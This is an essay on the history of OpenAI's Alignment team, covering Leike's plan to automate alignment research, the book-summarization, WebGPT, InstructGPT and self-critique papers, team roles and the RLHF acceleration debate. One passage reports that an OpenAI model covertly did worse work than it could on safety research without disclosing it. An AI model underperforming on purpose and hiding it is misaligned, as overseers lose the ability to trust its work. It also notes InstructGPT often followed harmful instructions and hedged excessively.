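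OpenAI conceded that this might be wrong, and that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if they were not properly aligned. Researchers at MIRI and others close to them believed something similar. They thought that good alignment research requires a general ability to find ways of achieving goals, and that a system with that ability could use it against people.

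Leike replied with the example of a theorem prover, whose proofs a simple program can check, so people can use them without trusting the system that found them. This shows that some useful systems are safe, but only for the part of alignment research that people can state as formal mathematics. For the rest, he expected to settle the question by building weaker systems and seeing whether they helped.

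Another objection was that a model might learn the wrong goal even from a perfect training signal, and the error might appear only in new situations. Leike had not yet seen a convincing case of this in language models. He thought people could detect and correct such errors if they kept evaluating models after release and retrained them whenever conditions changed. This reply again depends on people being able to evaluate what the models do.

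### Will the help arrive in time?

Day-to-day alignment research, like most other AI research, consists mostly of writing code, training models and looking at results. Leike therefore accepted in *alignment mvp* that a system close to the one he wanted might speed up AI in general more than it sped up alignment. He argued that companies would automate AI research anyway. If so, his plan wouldn't cause the acceleration, but alignment researchers still wouldn't have any more time.

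His later, better reply was that alignment research was short of talented people, and that automation would let a company do more of it by assigning more computers. He thought it would be easier to ask for those computers than to ask colleagues to stop work they were excited about. The plan then depends on the company agreeing to provide them.

It also depends on how quickly AI improves once it becomes useful. In an interview with Filan in December 2021, Christiano guessed that one to five years would pass between AI systems that double human productivity and systems that make human labor obsolete. He thought someone like Yudkowsky would see a good chance that it would take only a month. An automated researcher could do a great deal in five years, but people would hardly have time to review its work in a month.

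### How the bet looks in 2026

AI systems have become capable researchers, as Leike expected. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

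Leike wrote in 2022 that choosing better what to work on could greatly improve alignment research, even if people still did all the engineering. He added that he would least like to entrust this choice to models whose alignment was in doubt. The worry about acceleration also remains, since a model that chooses good experiments can help make AI more capable as well as safer.

The evidence on trust is less encouraging. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had done worse work than it could have on some safety research without saying so. A reviewer who correctly rejects every bad piece of research may still not notice this kind of underperformance.

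## Who did the work, and how the team grew through 2022

OpenAI seems never to have published a list of Leike's team members. The best evidence of who did the work is the author notes in four papers from 2021 and 2022. The papers also show how far the team got with its plan.

### Summarizing whole books

In September 2021 the team published the results of its largest project under Christiano. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarize novels, which are too long for labelers to read every time they judge a summary. They split the job into a tree of smaller ones:

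1. A simple program cuts the book into short passages.
2. The model summarizes each passage. It learns to do this first by imitating summaries that labelers write, and then through RLHF.
3. The program joins a run of neighboring summaries, typically 10 to 13, into a new text, and the same model summarizes that.
4. The program and the model keep joining and summarizing until a single summary covers the whole book.

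Each summary is roughly five to ten times shorter than its input. The model is also given earlier summaries from the same level, which supply the story so far. Labelers judge a summary only against the text the model was given. At higher levels that text is itself a set of summaries, so labelers can check a summary of half a novel in minutes. Each judgment would have cost more than 50 times as much if they had read whole books.

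For the final test, labelers read 40 popular books from 2020, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. They wrote their own summaries and rated the others from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and over 15% scored a 5, and human summaries sometimes got the same scores. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

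Some errors came from splitting books into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. A love affair that builds up through many small details can also disappear from the summary, because no single detail is important enough to include in a chapter summary. Wu and colleagues described their method as a version of both Christiano's iterated amplification and Leike's recursive reward modeling, so these problems matter for both proposals. More training higher up the tree didn't help, as a model trained on only the first branch did about as well as one trained on the whole tree.

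The project also helped answer whether labelers' time would be better spent writing good examples, a question the 2020 summarization paper had left open. On short passages, a model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries, even though making a comparison took labelers only a third as long as writing a summary. With half as much data, the two methods performed about equally well.

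According to the author note, Wu and Ouyang contributed equally, and Ziegler, Stiennon and Lowe worked on the project full-time for most of its duration. Leike and Christiano "managed the team", presumably one after the other, since Christiano left in January. Leike was the only one of the seven authors who was not on the 2020 roster.

### WebGPT

In December 2021, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues reported in *WebGPT* that they had taught GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model sees the question and part of a web page, then gives a command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. When it stops browsing, it writes an answer based on the passages it has quoted. The quotations make the labelers' job easier, because they can check whether a source supports a claim instead of researching the claim from scratch.

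The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons between answers. Their best model wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. The 56% is the more meaningful result, since many questions on Reddit get only a few careless answers. Choosing the best of 64 answers won 68% of comparisons against a model trained only by imitation, while reinforcement learning won 58%.

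But a labeler who relies on quotations rewards the model for finding convincing ones, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Nakano and colleagues suggested addressing this with debate, by training models to find evidence on both sides.

Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton, Suchir Balaji and John Schulman jointly led the project, wrote most of the code, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. Wu and Ouyang gave advice, and Wu also contributed code. Leike and Lowe appear only in the acknowledgements, for helpful discussions. Nakano and colleagues also thanked Christiano and Barnes for suggesting the project, and Dario Amodei for suggesting that they work on factual errors. All three had left OpenAI by the time the paper appeared.

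Unlike the book paper, the WebGPT paper does not describe its work as an Alignment team project. WebGPT may be one of the "other similar efforts" at OpenAI that Christiano had mentioned that spring, when he was asked whether he still thought people interested in alignment research should apply to the company.

### InstructGPT

The team's work on OpenAI's commercial service led to InstructGPT in early 2022. Leike described the problem with GPT-3 to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. A customer who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back more requests of the same kind, about climate change or the Big Bang.

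For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to help train GPT-3. The contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked four to nine of its answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The rest of the training followed the summarization work.

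This training made the model worse at some standard tests, such as translation and reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues called such a loss an "alignment tax", and worried that companies would avoid any method with a high one. They reduced it by adding a second term to the quantity that training maximizes:

$$\text{objective}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(x)\big]$$

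*R* is the reward from the summarization work, including its penalty for drifting from the original model. The new term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text *x* from GPT-3's original training data, *D*<sub>pretrain</sub>, and γ sets how much this counts. Adding this term removed most of the performance losses without making labelers like the answers less.

People preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was first given examples of following instructions. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should only use information from the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, usually followed harmful instructions,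 and was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to write something toxic.

InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it responded that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspected that this happened because they had told labelers to reward humility. The model also treated some false premises as true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers thought its training data contained too few questions with false premises.

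"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" lists 20 authors, nine of them as primary authors. A note in the paper describes the work as a joint project of the Alignment team and names Lowe and Leike as team leads, with Lowe as the contact. Christiano is a primary author for work he did before he left OpenAI. Schulman and Hilton are also listed, but not as primary authors.

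### Models that criticize summaries

The fourth paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (June 2022), was the team's most direct test of AI-assisted evaluation. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to point out flaws in summaries, then asked labelers to find as many flaws as they could, either alone or with eight criticisms from the model to choose from. Labelers who had the criticisms found about 50% more flaws.

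A labeler with a list of criticisms might accept bad ones, so the researchers also used summaries that people had written to be misleading, each with a planted flaw. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both cases (73% and 71%), so the extra criticisms were not mostly invalid. Many of them were minor, however. The task was also not very hard, taking a labeler at most about ten minutes, so the result may not carry over to work that people cannot judge.

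In the paper, the team also measured the gap between the flaws a model detects and the flaws it can describe. The model wrote two answers, and the researchers chose the better one in two ways. The first used the model's own quality score. The second had the model criticize both answers and people judge how serious the criticisms were. The score picked better answers for summaries, which is the gap that worried Leike. The criticisms worked better for adding numbers and for a reading test, so the gap depends on the task.

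William Saunders, Catherine Yeh and Wu contributed equally to the paper, and Wu was again the contact. Leike is listed last, the position usually given to the senior researcher. Only Wu and Ouyang remained from the 2020 roster.

### The roles of Wu, Ouyang, Lowe and Schulman

| Person | Book summaries | WebGPT | InstructGPT | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Wu | Joint first author | Adviser and programmer | Primary author | Joint first author |
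| Long Ouyang | Joint first author | Adviser | First-named primary author | Author |
| Ryan Lowe | Full-time contributor | Thanked | Team lead | No credit |
| Jan Leike | Manager | Thanked | Team lead | Last author |
| John Schulman | Not an author | Joint leader | Author | Thanked |
| Jacob Hilton | Not an author | Joint leader | Author | Thanked |
| Paul Christiano | Manager | Suggested it | Primary author | Thanked |

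Only Wu and Ouyang are authors on all four papers, and both had been on Christiano's team. Wu did the most to connect the old program with the new one. He was a leading author on both papers about helping people judge hard tasks, and he wrote the August 2022 plan with Leike and Schulman.

Christiano (2023) wrote in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that Lowe ended up leading the effort to put the team's method into production, and that this effort became a separate team. Leike, by contrast, said in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, his 2023 interview with Filan, that the alignment team of 2022 had two parts, "practical alignment" for OpenAI's most capable current models and "scalable alignment" for problems that did not exist yet. Lowe probably ran the practical part, whether or not it was a separate team. Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for 80,000 Hours in 2023, introduced him as OpenAI's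 head of alignment since 2021, so Leike was probably senior to Lowe.

Schulman's position is harder to establish. He invented PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for both WebGPT and InstructGPT, but none of the four papers names him as a head of the Alignment team. In the discussion below his essay, Christiano wrote that he thought "John Schulman's team" had built ChatGPT, and described Schulman as focused on reinforcement learning. However, Christiano had left almost two years before ChatGPT came out. Hilton's 2022 post lists an RL team separately from the Alignment team, so Schulman probably led a neighboring group that worked closely with Leike's.

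### Did this work speed up AI?

InstructGPT was a product as well as a research project. Kahn reported that OpenAI made it the default for all customers of its only commercial product. Critics of such work worry that making AI more useful brings dangerous systems closer, a concern Christiano had mentioned in 2021.

Christiano's 2023 essay was partly a reply to this objection. He argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' income at the time, because training by imitation worked nearly as well, and that others would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more important. As in 2021, he thought safety researchers were too small a part of the field to speed it up much. If they held back, people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly. He also saw benefits in the work, since researchers could not study the failures of RLHF properly until someone had made it work, and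 more ambitious methods such as debate build on it. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which came out two months after ChatGPT, found this hard to believe. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. He also blamed ChatGPT for a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because its chat window was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

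Christiano and the commenter disagreed less than it seemed. The commenter was comparing his $10 billion with a total of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the commenter thought it was closer to 8 to 16. Both figures are guesses about the effect of the whole release, and RLHF was only part of it.

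The team's own results count against Christiano's claim about imitation. About 73% of the time, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to a model of the same size trained only on written examples. Ouyang and colleagues argued that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. A company that believes this has a commercial reason to do alignment work, and the work is likely to make its products more attractive.

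Christiano replied that he had seen only modest differences between two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Participants in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that this comparison is not a clean test, because both models depended on human feedback. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning and text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that people rated highest. The models may also have had different training data.

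The other disagreement was about whether someone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought Schulman would have built something as good as ChatGPT anyway. The commenter answered that Schulman also cared about safety, so his example doesn't show what people indifferent to safety would have done. Another objection was that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work on it had no benefit either. He replied that doing something sooner still matters, which is true, but it applies to the harm as much as to the benefit.

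Christiano also conceded that he had expected debate and methods that split up tasks to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and that he was wrong by about a factor of 100. Safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. This is a stronger criticism of the early work than the argument about ChatGPT, because it does not depend on estimates of how much the work sped up AI.

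### From seven people to about thirty

In August 2022, Hilton estimated in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that the company had about 30 researchers working on alignment, 100 on capabilities and 15 on policy. The alignment team had seven people in late 2020, so the number of alignment researchers seems to have more than quadrupled in under two years.

But the two figures cover different groups. The seven were members of one team, which excluded the interpretability researchers of the time. Hilton's 30 is a rough count, by subject, of researchers across the company, and may include people on neighboring teams, such as those who built WebGPT. Counting the same way in 2020 would have given more than seven, so the real growth was probably less than fourfold.

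There seems to be no public figure for the size of Leike's own team in 2022. The author notes suggest a rough minimum of 12 people, counting InstructGPT's primary authors and everyone who wrote the paper on criticism, but not Christiano. Some of the 12 may have belonged to other teams. If Hilton counted everyone on Leike's team, the team had at most 30 people.

Leike's own figure closest to this period is from July 2023, when he told Filan that the new Superalignment team had "about 20-ish people" and might reach 30 by the end of the year. That team continued only the work of the old team's scalable half. The practical half's work had moved to other parts of OpenAI after ChatGPT's success, and Leike thought more than a hundred people were probably working on it there.
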